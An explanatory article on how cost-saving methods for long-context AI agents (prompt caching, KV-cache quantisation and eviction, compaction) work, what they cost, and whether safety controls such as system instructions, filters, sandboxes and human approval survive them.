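# Cheaper long-context inference, long-running autonomous AI agents and deployment safety

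## How long-running AI agents work and what keeps them safe

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as running a command, searching the web or editing a file, and using each result to choose what to do next. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this loop of acting, observing and updating memory to distinguish agents from chatbots that answer once and stop. Some agents finish within seconds, while others work for hours on one task, such as repairing a large piece of software. Over a long run, an agent builds up a long record of commands, outputs and notes, which the model rereads at every step. Storing and rereading that record accounts for much of the cost of the run. Engineers have found many ways to reduce this cost, but some of them change the model or the text that the agent's safety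 controls depend on.

### One agent, step by step

An agent has two parts, a model and a harness. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness is ordinary software that carries out the actions specified in the model's output and selects the text the model receives next.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, gives a short example in its developer documentation. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The model requests a test run, and the harness runs the tests and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model next requests the contents of the source file and the test file. It then requests an edit and a second test run, in which all three tests pass. The model's last message reports the fix and requests no action, so the harness ends the loop.

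After every action, the harness appends the request and its result to all the earlier text and sends everything back to the model, as *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness has to resend everything because the model keeps nothing between requests. *A model remembers nothing* (Batitskaia, 2026) illustrates this with a made-up conversation. Anyone can write one, including the model's own replies, and send it to the model, which will continue from it because it has no other record to check against.

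Engineers count this text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. A model's context is all the tokens it can take into account at one step, and its context window is the most tokens the context can hold, including the model's output. Four steps on a test file use far fewer tokens than the limit. But a single request can set off hundreds of actions, Bolin points out, and one large file can add thousands of tokens at once. Unless the developer sets a cap, the loop runs until the model stops requesting actions, which may take a long time if the instruction is open-ended, such as "improve this codebase".

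### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Most language models are transformers, which relate each token to all the tokens before it through a calculation called attention. In every layer, each token has a key and a value, both lists of numbers. The model compares the token it is working on with the keys of earlier tokens, and draws more heavily on the values whose keys match strongly. In an ordinary transformer, a token's key and value stay the same when later text arrives, so the host (whoever runs the model on hardware) can compute them once and keep them in a store called the KV cache.

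Running a model on an input, or inference, has two phases. During prefill, the model processes the input and fills the cache. During decode, it generates the output one token at a time and adds a cache entry for each. The cache holds one key and one value per token per layer, and the model reads all of it at every decoding step, according to *AnchorKV* (2026), which proposes a way to compress it. The model's designers fix the number of layers and the size of the keys and values, so doubling the context doubles the cache. *MeltKV* (2026), another compression proposal, identifies repeatedly loading the cache as the main bottleneck when contexts are long, because the chip has to wait for data to arrive from memory.

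*What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026), a survey of methods for shrinking the cache, reports that at a hundred thousand tokens the cache already takes up more of the chip's memory than the model does. The length at which the cache overtakes the model must vary with the model and with how many requests share the chip.

Agents are a hard case because they add to the record at every step, then reread all of it to produce the next action, which may be only a line long. *Cache Engineering for Agents* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts cache reads at 82.4% of the total bill for agents that use a model over the internet and are billed by the token.

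### The main ways to save

Prompt caching is the least disruptive method. The host keeps the KV cache for a while after each request, so the next request can continue from where the last one ended instead of prefilling the whole record again. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, as of December 2026, the cache lasts five minutes or an hour, depending on what the customer pays to store it. Reading from it costs a tenth of the price of fresh input on most models, and a fortieth on the recent Claude Fable 5.2.

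The cache can be reused only if the new text begins with exactly the old text, so changing one word near the start makes the cache unusable for everything after it. This affects how the harness updates safety instructions. Bolin explains that when a user changes Codex's permissions during a run, the harness preserves the cache by appending a message with the new permissions and leaving the old message in place. The context then contains both the current permissions and the ones they replaced.

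Quantisation stores each number with fewer bits. A host can apply it to the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) or to the KV cache. Colaco and Lahjouji treat KIVI as the reference method for quantising the cache. KIVI stores most keys and values at two bits per number and keeps the most recent ones at full precision. This keeps every token in the cache, most of them at lower precision. Quantisation slows the cache's growth, but *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) points out that the cache still grows in proportion to the context.

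Eviction deletes entries. StreamingLLM, a well-known method, keeps the first few tokens and a moving window of recent ones and drops everything in between. Another method, H2O, adds up how much attention each token has received so far and keeps the tokens with the highest totals, along with some recent ones. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) distinguishes eviction, which changes which entries remain, from quantisation, which changes how precisely the host stores them. A host can use both at once.

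A model's designers can also build the saving into its attention. Some designs store less: DeepSeek-V2 keeps one small compressed vector for each token and reconstructs the keys and values from it, while Mamba-type models keep a summary of fixed size however long the text becomes. Other designs, called "sparse", store everything but read only the earlier tokens that seem relevant to each new one, which saves reading time but not memory. Most of these changes require training, so they usually come with the model, whereas a host can add eviction or quantisation to a finished model.

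Compaction shortens the text itself. When the context nears its limit, the harness replaces the older history with something shorter, usually a model-written summary, and the agent continues from there. In Codex, the replacement includes an encrypted item, so the user cannot read all of what survived. Compaction also interferes with prompt caching, because it rewrites the beginning of the text and forces the host to prefill whatever follows. For this reason, when Fu and colleagues tried keeping only the latest twelve rounds of tool output, it cost 1.85 times as much as keeping everything. Common harnesses therefore wait until the context passes a threshold and then cut most of the history at once.

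Apart from prompt caching, nearly all of these methods give something up. Colaco and Lahjouji describe them all as ways to fit the record into a fixed budget while losing as little accuracy as possible on whatever comes next. They derive a lower bound on the error rate of any method whose budget is smaller than the amount of information the task requires. Above that bound, they argue, the two most important properties are the ability to retrieve dropped information and access to the next question when choosing what to keep. Eviction and summarising usually have neither property.

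A safety instruction looks like a difficult case on this account. "Never touch the production database" may go unused for three hundred steps before the one step where it matters, and nothing in between marks it as important. It is harder to guess whether a given method would keep or drop the instruction, and only experiments can settle that. A rule that favours recent text would drop an early instruction, but Colaco and Lahjouji note that methods which add up attention over the whole run tend to keep early tokens for too long, which would protect it.

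### Where the safety controls sit

Safety controls are everything that limits a model's harmful behaviour, from trained refusals to a person who can halt a run. No single control is reliable enough alone, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses "defence-in-depth", which combines a safety-trained model with input and output filters and content monitoring. Anthropic likewise argues, in an April 2026 piece on trustworthy agents, that an agent's behaviour depends on its model, harness, tools and environment, and that a careless setup of the harness, tools or environment can undo good training. When judging cheaper deployments, it is useful to know where in the system each control operates.

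Some controls are in the model's weights. During training, developers reward the model for declining dangerous requests, and every copy of the weights retains the resulting behavior. However, anyone who has the weights can change it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of twenty ways to govern AI at the point of use, finds that fine-tuning (further training by a later user) removes controls inside the model, while those on an outside platform can persist.

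Other controls are written instructions in the model's context. Before the user's first request, Codex inserts a message that describes which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission. The company that deploys an agent can add its own rules. These instructions work only while they are in the context and the model follows them. Anthropic warns in its documentation that compaction may not preserve specific instructions from early in a conversation. It advises developers to put lasting rules in a file named CLAUDE.md, which the harness inserts again on every request.

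A third location is the host's serving software, which includes filters, guard models (separate models that classify inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe), account checks, rate limits and logs. Commercial providers already have working technology for fifteen of Ansari's twenty mechanisms, which span several of these locations. Ansari adds that mechanisms that depend on a platform are less effective when people run a model on their own hardware.

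Developers can also limit what an agent's actions can do from outside the model. OpenAI's Codex documentation distinguishes the sandbox, which sets what the agent is technically able to do, from the approval policy, which sets when it must ask for approval. A sandbox that blocks network access keeps blocking it no matter what has dropped out of the agent's context. Claude Code's harness similarly offers caps on steps and spending, as well as hooks, which are small programs that run outside the context and can reject an action before it happens. These barriers have gaps. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only the command tool that Codex supplies, and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

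The last part is the person, who may approve actions one by one, review the finished work or stop a run. This oversight is adjustable. Claude Code can ask before it acts, accept file edits automatically or skip the prompts altogether, and Anthropic advises developers to use that last mode only in isolated environments. OpenAI (2026) describes how its own staff use Codex and lists human approval among the controls a security team needs, along with limits on access and records that explain what an agent did.

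| Where the control sits | Examples | How the saving methods touch it |
|---|---|---|
| In the weights | Trained refusals | Weight quantisation and new attention designs change the model itself. Cache quantisation and eviction change the data it works from. |
| In the context | System instructions, permissions, project rules | Compaction can reword or omit them, eviction can delete their entries, cache quantisation can blur them, and sparse attention can pass over them. |
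| In the serving software | Filters, guard models, account checks, logs | No direct effect, but a move to a cheaper host can leave them behind. |
| Around the agent | Sandbox, tool permissions, hooks, spending caps | No direct effect. |
| With a person | Approval, review, stopping a run | No direct effect, but lower cost may change how often anyone looks. |

Prompt caching barely appears in the table because it reuses results the model has already computed and changes neither the weights nor the text. Compaction has slightly wider effects than the table shows, because a monitor or reviewer who sees only the shortened record has less information.

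### Three questions for the evidence

Whether these methods matter for safety depends on three questions, and each calls for a different sort of evidence.

A smaller cache does not guarantee a cheaper run, as the trimming experiment showed. An agent that has lost a detail may take extra steps to recover it, so the relevant measure is the total cost of a finished task.

If cost is what holds people back now, cheaper runs might lead to more misuse or more unattended operation, where nobody reviews each step or stands ready to approve it. If the obstacle is that agents make mistakes, or that organisations do not trust them, a price cut will change less. Attackers and defenders also pay the same prices. Records of use and incidents are better evidence of the effects of cheaper runs than predictions based on price.

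Controlled experiments can test whether the safety controls in a model's weights and context survive a cheaper deployment. A researcher runs the same model with and without a cost-saving method and counts refusals or broken instructions. Whether controls in the serving software survive depends on who hosts the model and what that host chooses, or has a duty, to keep in place. One proposal, called inheritance of controls, would require anyone who deploys a cheaper version of a model to keep the original model's safety controls.

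## What the authors of efficiency methods say about misuse and safeguards

The proposal that deployments inherit the base model's safeguards comes from one sentence in the last appendix of *Still*, a technical paper by O'Neill, Sandomirsky and colleagues (2026). All of them work at Baseten, a company that runs AI models for paying customers. They trained a small network that reads a model's full KV cache and writes a much shorter one, which the model then uses instead. (They call this compaction too, although it shortens the cache and not the text.) They warn that cheaper long-context models could lower the cost of harmful automation and of surveillance over long records. Their method adds no new generative capabilities, they write, but "responsible deployment should inherit the base model's safety, privacy, and access-control safeguards". They also want deployments to treat the shortened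 caches as sensitive.

"Base model" here means the model to which someone applies the method. O'Neill and colleagues do not explain what inheriting its safeguards would involve, and the answer depends on the safeguard. Their method leaves the model's weights unchanged, so trained refusals stay in the weights, though the model now works from a cache produced by a second network. A system instruction in the shortened part of the context survives only as well as that network preserves it. A new host has to install its own filters and account checks. The method was tested on open-weight Qwen and Gemma models, which anyone can download. A downloaded copy comes without the filters and account checks of a commercial service, so there may be little access control to inherit.

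### Six statements side by side

Passages like this one are called impact statements, and conferences often require them. Five other 2026 papers on long contexts have one, and their authors take different positions.

Two of the papers are about agents. *COMEM* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a second, smaller model that summarises the agent's history while the agent keeps working. *ACON* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) improves the written guidelines that a model follows when it compresses an agent's history or the latest tool output.

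The other three change how a model handles long text in general. In *Jet-Long*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) aim to stretch a finished model's context window without retraining it. In *Training-Inference Consistent Segmented Execution for Long-Context LLMs*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to read text in segments, so that it learns under the same limits it will run under. *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GDWM, a method in which the model briefly trains a small set of add-on weights on the text it is reading.

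| Authors | Benefit claimed | Misuse or harm named | Safeguards, and who should carry them |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | Lower memory and serving costs, long contexts on limited hardware | Cheaper harmful automation, surveillance over long records, systems that process sensitive documents | Deployments should inherit the base model's safety, privacy and access controls and treat shortened caches as sensitive |
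| Zhang and colleagues | Less computing and energy, capable agents on limited hardware | Cheaper automated cyberattacks and large-scale social engineering | Alignment and guardrails, with nobody named as responsible |
| Mei and colleagues | Less computing | Wider or more frequent use, with the usual risks of generative models | The system around the model: alignment, access control, data handling and monitoring, with no limits on efficiency methods |
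| Tang and colleagues | Long inputs without the cost of retraining | Disinformation, surveillance, data extraction, amplified bias, personal data left in caches | Deployers should keep caches no longer than raw input, and otherwise follow standard practice for open-weight models |
| Kang and colleagues | Less computing, easier access for researchers with few resources | Nothing specific | Only the general considerations for any autonomous system |
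| Shang and colleagues | Wider access, less energy | Misinformation, handling of sensitive content | Standard privacy practices, access control and content safety, with nobody named as responsible |

### Whether lower cost counts as a risk

Zhang and colleagues link price to harm most directly. They argue that cheaper agents are cheaper for attackers too, so alignment and guardrails matter more as the cost of running agents falls. Shang and colleagues make a weaker version of this argument, that lower costs could amplify existing risks.

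Mei and colleagues accept that efficiency may lead to wider use, but they attribute any resulting harm to the base model and the deployment setting. Tang and colleagues similarly write that their method adds no "new risk axes" to those of the base model. These positions are compatible with Zhang's, because a method can make an existing kind of risk more common without adding a new one. The authors disagree instead about whether the method is responsible for the increase.

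The results in *Jet-Long* make the distinction between old and new risks harder to apply. At 128,000 tokens, an unmodified Qwen3-8B model scored 3% on a standard set of long-context tasks, and the new method raised that to about 69%. Tang and colleagues list longer surveillance prompts among the risks of the base model, but the base model could hardly have handled prompts of that length. However, an older free method called Self-Extend scored 68.5% on the same test, so someone planning surveillance gained almost nothing from this paper. That comparison supports Tang and colleagues' reassurance better than their distinction between old and new risks does.

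Mei and colleagues write that GDWM introduces no new task capabilities, but it raised a small Qwen model's average score on six long-text tasks from 21.4 to 40.3. The fourfold saving they report is relative to another method that trains on the text while processing it. Ordinary inference involves no such training, so a host would save money by switching to GDWM only if it was already using something more expensive.

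Kang and colleagues foresee no specific harm beyond what applies to autonomous systems generally, while Zhang's team names cyberattacks. Both teams work on nearly the same problem, compressing the histories of long-running agents, and both published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Because the technologies are so similar, the difference probably reflects how the teams think about misuse, or how much effort they put into their statements.

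### Where the authors place the duty

Only Mei and colleagues discuss restricting efficiency methods, and they reject the idea. They prefer safeguards "at the system level", meaning base-model alignment, access control, careful handling of private data and monitoring in the application. There is a good case for this, because the same optimisation works equally well for a hospital summarising records and for a fraudster, while a host that can see accounts and requests has at least some chance of telling them apart.

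But their argument depends on the base model's alignment surviving the method, and this is less obvious for GDWM than for most methods. GDWM trains add-on weights on whatever text the user supplies, and Ansari's study found that further training can remove controls inside a model. The effect on refusals may well be negligible, because GDWM makes only 8 to 32 small updates and the add-on weights start from zero with each new text. But the paper's main experiments measure only task scores and speed, so they don't show whether refusals change. The concern is greater for Shang's method, because it permanently retrains the model's own weights.

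O'Neill's proposal is compatible with Mei's, and both leave the efficiency method unrestricted and rely on safeguards elsewhere. Inheritance gives a deployer a standard to meet, which is whatever protected the original model, while "system level" safeguards could be stronger or weaker than the original's. Tang and colleagues also use the word "inherit", but they mean that the stretched model has the risks of the underlying model by default. O'Neill is recommending that safeguards be inherited, which requires someone to act.

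The most concrete duty in any of the statements is Tang's privacy rule that deployers should apply the same retention policy to caches as to raw input. An auditor could check whether they do. O'Neill and colleagues ask for caches to be treated as "sensitive" but leave the details to the host. A cache is computed from the user's text and can stand in for it, so a host that deletes a document but keeps the cache still has the information. Shortening the cache does not solve this. In one test by O'Neill and colleagues, a model summarised lawsuits from shortened caches and kept 74% to 95% of the advantage of having the full text, for documents of up to 64,000 tokens. Someone with both the cache and the model could learn a good deal about the case.

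None of the six teams gives itself a specific safety task, such as testing refusals before releasing code. Zhang and colleagues come closest, saying they hope their work will encourage research into architectures that are both efficient and safe.

### How much weight the statements can bear

Impact statements are evidence of what researchers think, or at least of what they are willing to publish. Five of these six teams name a possible misuse, and three of them tie it directly to lower costs. So people who build the methods, not only outside critics, are aware of the concern. Six statements are too few to estimate how common each view is in the field.

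There are also reasons to discount these statements. An author who has to write one may name a familiar risk without having thought much about it, and "misinformation" and "standard safeguards" are easy phrases to use. Authors also want people to use their methods, which gives them a reason to attribute the risk to something else. O'Neill's statement is slightly more persuasive in this respect, because a duty on deployers would fall on companies like the authors' own employer.

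The claimed benefits also need checking. Zhang and colleagues claim energy savings, as do Shang and colleagues, but both teams' main experiments measure time and memory. Zhang's team also expects its method to help on limited hardware, but tested it on data-centre chips. Tang and colleagues are more careful and state that they did not directly measure any benefit for energy use or coding agents.

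### Three claims to test

Despite their differences, the statements contain three claims that evidence could support or undermine. The first is that these methods lower the cost of long runs. Kang and colleagues, the one team that foresees no specific harm, provide the most direct figure. They estimate that compressing the history cut the price of an agent's task from 33.1 to 28.5 cents, before any discount for prompt caching. The saving is modest, and in a separate test the compressed runs took longer. A fuller test would leave caching on, since hosts usually run agents that way.

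The second claim, that misuse gets cheaper, does not follow automatically from the first, because the savings may go mainly to large hosts. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the method made agents 70% faster when a server handled 64 requests at once, but only 2% faster with 16. An attacker running a few agents on private hardware might see almost no benefit, and one who rents a model from a large host would benefit only if the host passed the savings on. One of the agents they tested also fixed fewer software problems with the summaries (62.7%) than with its full history (69.0%), so the cost of each success fell by less than the cost of each attempt. None of the six papers offers evidence that cost was holding attackers back.

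The inheritance proposal depends on the third claim, that safeguards carry over. The main experiments in these papers do not test whether refusals and instructions survive, and some details of the methods suggest that this should be tested. O'Neill's network learned to reproduce the original model's answers to multiple-choice questions about financial filings, literature, legal documents and code. The training did not specifically reward it for preserving refusals or rules. When the network shortened the cache repeatedly, as it would in a long run, the model almost always failed tests that required it to recall an exact string, so it might retain the rule that some folder is off limits but lose the folder's name.

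Kang's method has a different weakness, because it can refine its guidelines to drop information that successful runs didn't use. A rule against deleting files might look unused in every run where the agent had no reason to delete anything. The method leaves the system prompt intact, so the rules most at risk are those given later, such as a user's correction halfway through a task.

For *Jet-Long*, whether a tester can use the original model as the standard depends on the length of the input. Within the model's original context window, the method reduces to the original calculation, so trained behaviour should carry over almost exactly. Without the method, models differ in how far beyond the window they keep working. The unmodified Qwen3-8B scored 61% at twice its window and 3% at four times, while an unmodified Llama 3 model scored almost nothing at twice its window. At lengths where the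 original model no longer works, a tester would have to choose another standard, such as how often the same model refuses the same request in a short conversation.

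## The arithmetic of a long run

How much a smaller cache or a lower price saves depends on how memory use and the number of tokens reread grow with the length of a run. Memory use grows in proportion to the context, while the number of tokens the model rereads grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. A large price cut can therefore allow only a relatively small increase in length.

### Memory per token

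Within each layer of a transformer, attention runs several times in parallel, in units called heads. Each KV head stores its own key and value for every token, and the head dimension is how many numbers each of these contains. So:

cache bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

A large model with 80 layers, 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes of cache per token, or about 0.33 MB. The first 2 counts one key and one value. A context of 262,144 tokens therefore needs 86 GB. Fu and colleagues ran their serving tests on chips with 80 GB each, so one agent's cache would not fit on such a chip even before the host loaded any of the model.

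Quantising the cache from 16 bits per number to 4 shrinks it to a quarter of its size, about 21 GB (slightly more in practice, because the method also stores scaling factors). Using only 8 KV heads already saves memory in this example. In older designs every attention head kept its own keys and values, so with 64 heads the cache would be eight times as large.

The formula describes an ordinary transformer. Martin Alderson, a software developer, writes in *Watch out for cache read costs* that DeepSeek's recent compressed designs hold a million tokens in around 5 GB. That is about 5 KB per token, roughly 1/65 of the figure in the worked example. Two models with the same context window can therefore use very different amounts of a host's memory.

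### Tokens read over a whole run

Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and adds 1,000 tokens per turn, where a turn is one call to the model plus the action that follows. The model reads 10,000 tokens on the first turn, 11,000 on the second and 209,000 on the two-hundredth. Over n turns the total is:

tokens read = 10,000 × n + 1,000 × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

This comes to 21.9 million tokens for 200 turns and 83.8 million for 400, so doubling the length of the run multiplies the reading by 3.8. For the first twenty turns or so, the opening instructions account for most of the reading, and the total grows almost linearly. After that, the squared term accounts for most of it.

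exe.dev, a company that makes a coding agent called Shelley, points out that the total really depends on tokens multiplied by calls, and that conversations of the same length can differ a lot in how many calls they took. If the agent above took in 2,000 tokens per turn and finished in 100 turns, it would end with about the same context but read only 10.9 million tokens, half as much. For this reason exe.dev thinks it is a mistake for a harness to refuse to return a large file in one piece. The agent will read the whole file anyway, and five calls cost more than one. Splitting the work helps too. Two separate runs of 100 turns read 11.9 million tokens between them, against 21.9 million for a single run of 200, which is why exe.dev suggests starting a new conversation more often than feels natural.

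If reading were the only cost, a budget that covers 200 turns would cover only about 409 after a fourfold price cut, because the cost of reading grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Running ten times as long on the same budget would take a price cut of nearly a hundredfold.

In 2026, Anthropic cut the price of cache reads fourfold, from $1.00 per million tokens for Claude Fable 5 to $0.25 for its successor, Fable 5.1, and left every other price unchanged (*Claude Model Pricing*, 2026). If the model writes 200 of the 1,000 tokens added per turn, the cost of the 200-turn run falls from about $26 to $10. The original $26 now buys about 370 turns on Fable 5.1, a little less than double, because the customer still pays the old prices for output and for storing new text.

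### How compaction changes the growth

Suppose the harness resets the context to 10,000 tokens whenever it reaches 50,000. A reset happens every 40 turns, and the model reads an average of 29,500 tokens per turn, however long the run. The total now grows linearly, from 5.9 million tokens for 200 turns to 11.8 million for 400. After a fourfold price cut, the budget for 200 turns would therefore cover 800, compared with 409 without resets.

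Very long runs have to reset the context anyway, because it can't outgrow the model's context window. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's maximum input as 922,000 tokens, which the agent in this example would reach after about 900 turns. With resets, the total number of tokens read grows linearly, not quadratically, but this can still be expensive. A harness that resets from 900,000 tokens to 10,000 reads an average of about 455,000 tokens per turn, fifteen times as many as one that resets at 50,000.

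These totals leave out the cost of the resets. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists cached input at $0.40 per million tokens, output at $40, and new input that the host stores for reuse at $10. If the model rereads 50,000 tokens, writes a 5,000-token summary and then refills the cache with 10,000 tokens, a reset costs about 32 cents. A 200-turn run needs four resets, which cost $1.28 in total and save about $6.40 in reading costs. Compaction is worthwhile at these prices, unless losing details forces the agent to take many extra turns.

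The saving shrinks as cached reads get cheaper. At $0.20 per million tokens, compaction saves $3.20 of reading, while the four resets still cost about $1.24, because most of that is for output and refilling. The cost of refilling also helps explain why trimming made runs more expensive in Fu and colleagues' test, and why summaries in the same test saved only about 7%. If a harness drops the oldest tool result on every turn and keeps the latest twelve rounds, the host must reprocess about 12,000 tokens each time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's $10 per million, that costs 12 cents, as much as rereading 300,000 tokens from the cache.

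### The host's cost and the customer's price

The arithmetic so far has used list prices, which may not reflect the host's costs. The table applies recent prices per million tokens to the 200-turn run, in which about 21.7 million of the 21.9 million tokens come from the cache. The Fable 5.2 prices are from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the Gemini 4 Carbon prices, in force since 1 December 2026, are from Google Cloud.

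| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Cache reads over 200 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $1.00 | $50 | $21.69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $0.25 | $50 | $5.42 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $4.34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1.00 | $50 | $21.69 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | $8.68 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $4.34 |

The price of cached input has fallen much faster than the price of fresh input or output. A technical improvement in caching could explain this, but so could a host accepting a lower margin, and we can't tell which from prices alone.

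Some hosts also charge more for long requests. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed long-context prices for GPT-6 Astra that were twice the standard rate for input and cache and 1.5 times the standard rate for output. The current version lists no long-context rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, but the software directory TrustList reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra* that the surcharge still applies to the whole of any request above 272,000 input tokens. If TrustList is right, doubling the example run from 200 turns to 400 raises the cost of cache reads sixfold, from $8.68 to about $52.

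In Alderson's model of a session that starts at 60,000 tokens and adds 5,500 per turn, this surcharge changes which of two older models is cheaper. GPT-5.6 Sol costs slightly less than Claude Opus 5 over 20 turns ($2.16 against $2.32) but 70% more over 100 turns ($36.20 against $21.34). Anthropic used to double its input price above 200,000 tokens on Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, but it charges one rate at every length for its newer models. A customer whose runs cross such a threshold can save more by changing provider than by using most compression methods.

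Diogo (2026) argues in *(KV) Cache Rules Everything Around Me* that a cache read costs the host almost nothing, because the host has already done the calculation and the cache just sits in memory during a tool call. The expensive part is decode, which customers already pay for in the price of output. As evidence, Diogo notes that Anthropic does not count cache reads towards its input rate limits, which exist to protect capacity.

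The argument holds for prefill, but decode also gets more expensive as the context grows, while the price of an output token usually stays the same. In the 80-layer example, the cache takes up about 69 GB after 200 turns, and writing 200 tokens at that point means moving nearly 14 terabytes through the chip. Charging for cached input may partly be a way to recover that expense. The cache also takes up space while the agent waits for a tool to finish, which can keep another customer's cache out. When Fu and colleagues served a coding agent that used ordinary summarisation, output reached 313 tokens per second at a concurrency of 12 but fell to 146 at 14, because the caches no longer fitted and the host spent its time refilling them.

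Hosts can move idle caches to cheaper memory, and Alderson uses this to estimate the markup. In the 100-turn session on Opus 5, the customer pays $16.31 for cache reads. If the session lasts 3.3 hours and its cache takes up about 10 GB, that is around 50 cents per gigabyte-hour, while Amazon rents out ordinary server memory for less than one cent. The 10 GB figure assumes 30 KB per token, which is a guess. With the 328 KB per token from the worked example, the same payment comes to under 5 cents per gigabyte-hour. Neither figure includes the cost of the chip's own memory or the network that moves caches. The markup is probably large, but its size is very uncertain.

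Google charges separately for cache storage on some models. On its third-generation Pro model, storing a million tokens costs $4.50 per hour, and reading them costs another $0.20 to $0.40 per request. At Alderson's 30 KB per token, the storage charge would be 15 cents per gigabyte-hour.

The low price applies only when the text is still in the cache. Diogo replayed a large set of recorded coding runs through a cost simulator and got $1.07 million with perfect caching, but $1.97 million if only 89% of the input came from the cache, the rate reported for Claude Code. (Others have measured 95% for Claude Code, so the exact penalty is open to doubt.)

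The cache can expire while an agent waits for a person to reply, as exe.dev found in some conversations in its own records. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, refilling 200,000 tokens costs $2.00, while reading them from the cache costs 8 cents. A dozen approvals spread over the 200-turn run, each taking longer than the cache's standard 30 minutes, would about double the run's total cost of $12. The customer can avoid this by paying for 12-hour storage, which adds about $2 to the whole run. Approval steps can therefore be inexpensive if someone plans for them, but an agent that never waits for anyone doesn't have the problem.

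### Cost per accepted result

Customers want finished work, and some runs fail, so the price of a run alone can be misleading. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra's lower cost per task, which it attributes to fewer tokens, fewer retries and less rework. Fu and colleagues tested a small model, MiroThinker-1.7-Mini, on software repairs. Summarising the history earlier cut the cost of an attempt from 33.6 to 28.4 cents, but the success rate fell from 7.8% to 4.2%, so the cost per successful repair rose from $4.31 to $6.76.

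In that benchmark, automatic tests decide whether a repair works, so checking costs almost nothing. In most paid work a person has to look at the result. A fuller measure is therefore:

cost per accepted result = (run cost + checking cost) ÷ success rate

This assumes that someone checks every run, that the check is always right, and that the customer discards failures and tries again. At a 50% success rate, one good result takes two runs and two checks on average. The figures below are illustrative, with $60 standing for perhaps an hour of a skilled person's time.

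| Case | Run | Check | Success rate | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 | $60 | 50% | $140 |
| Run four times cheaper | $2.50 | $60 | 50% | $125 |
| Free run | $0 | $60 | 50% | $120 |
| More reliable agent | $10 | $60 | 60% | $117 |
| Check at half the price | $10 | $30 | 50% | $80 |

The fourfold price cut lowers the total by only 11%. Raising the success rate from 50% to 60% lowers it more than making the run free would. An efficiency method that reduces the success rate by even a few percentage points can cancel its own saving. At $2.50 a run, a success rate of 44% brings the total back to $142.

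After the price cut, checking makes up 96% of the cost of each checked run, up from 86%, so anyone who wants to reduce the bill further will look at the checking first. The cut also widens the gap in volume between checked and unchecked work. It raises the number of runs a customer can buy with $1,000 from 14 to 16 with checks, and from 100 to 400 without them.

The incentive has limits, though. Dropping the check saves $60 per run whether the run costs $10 or $2.50. If half the runs fail, checking pays for itself whenever using a bad result would do more than $120 of damage, whatever the run costs. The price of the run does matter when failures are easy to spot later and the only harm is having to run the agent again, because a cheaper run then makes each failure cheaper. People have less reason to check work like that, or work where somebody else would bear the damage.

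Cheaper runs can also lower the cost of checking, because an agent can do some of it. Suppose a second agent reviews every result, at the same cost as a run, and rejects 60% of the failures and none of the good work, leaving a person to check only 70% of the results. At $10 a run, this lowers the cost per accepted result from $140 to $124. At $2.50 a run, it lowers it from $125 to $94. The customer keeps a person in the process and still gets most of the benefit of the lower price, provided the reviewing agent is that accurate and doesn't tend to miss the same failures that the person would.

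## Measured savings in memory, money and energy

A token costs more to generate when the context is long. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, timed three open-weight models on Nvidia H100 data-centre chips and converted the speeds into costs at a rental price of $3.85 per chip-hour. Generating a token with a context window of 256,000 tokens, rather than 16,000, cost 3.6 times as much for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times as much for Kimi K2.6, and 7 times as much for Qwen 3 Coder Next.

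Request lengths in this test varied at random up to the full window, so the average request in the 256,000-token condition was about half that long. The team raised the number of simultaneous requests until output peaked, and timed only the decode phase. All the requests began with parts of the same text, so they could share one stored cache. Separate customers can't share a cache like this, so in ordinary service the memory would fill sooner and the penalty could be larger.

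The penalty is smaller for a single user. On a DGX Spark, a desktop machine that handled one request at a time, the time per token roughly doubled for several models from the shortest context to the longest.

### Cheaper attention designs

Qwen 3 Coder Next had the steepest rise even though its attention was already designed to use less memory and computation. Three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a fixed-size summary, and only the fourth stores a key and value for every token. The growing part of its cache is therefore a quarter of the size it would be if every layer stored them. The rise is probably so steep because the model uses only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token, which leaves so little other work that reading the cache soon takes up most of the time.

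Among other 2026 models, Step 3.7 Flash reaches a similar saving by having three of every four layers look back only 512 tokens, which at 256,000 tokens leaves about a quarter of a full cache. According to O'Neill and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 goes further by pooling neighbouring tokens into compact entries, reading only selected blocks of them, and adding a moving window of recent text. MiniMax M2.7 still uses full attention in every layer.

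### Compacting early and often

Belcak and colleagues also asked whether agents need long contexts. They compared a harness that keeps the full history with one that compacts it at a low threshold. When the history reaches that threshold, the model writes a brief for the rest of the job, and the harness starts a new conversation containing the original task and the brief. A more extreme version does this after every action.

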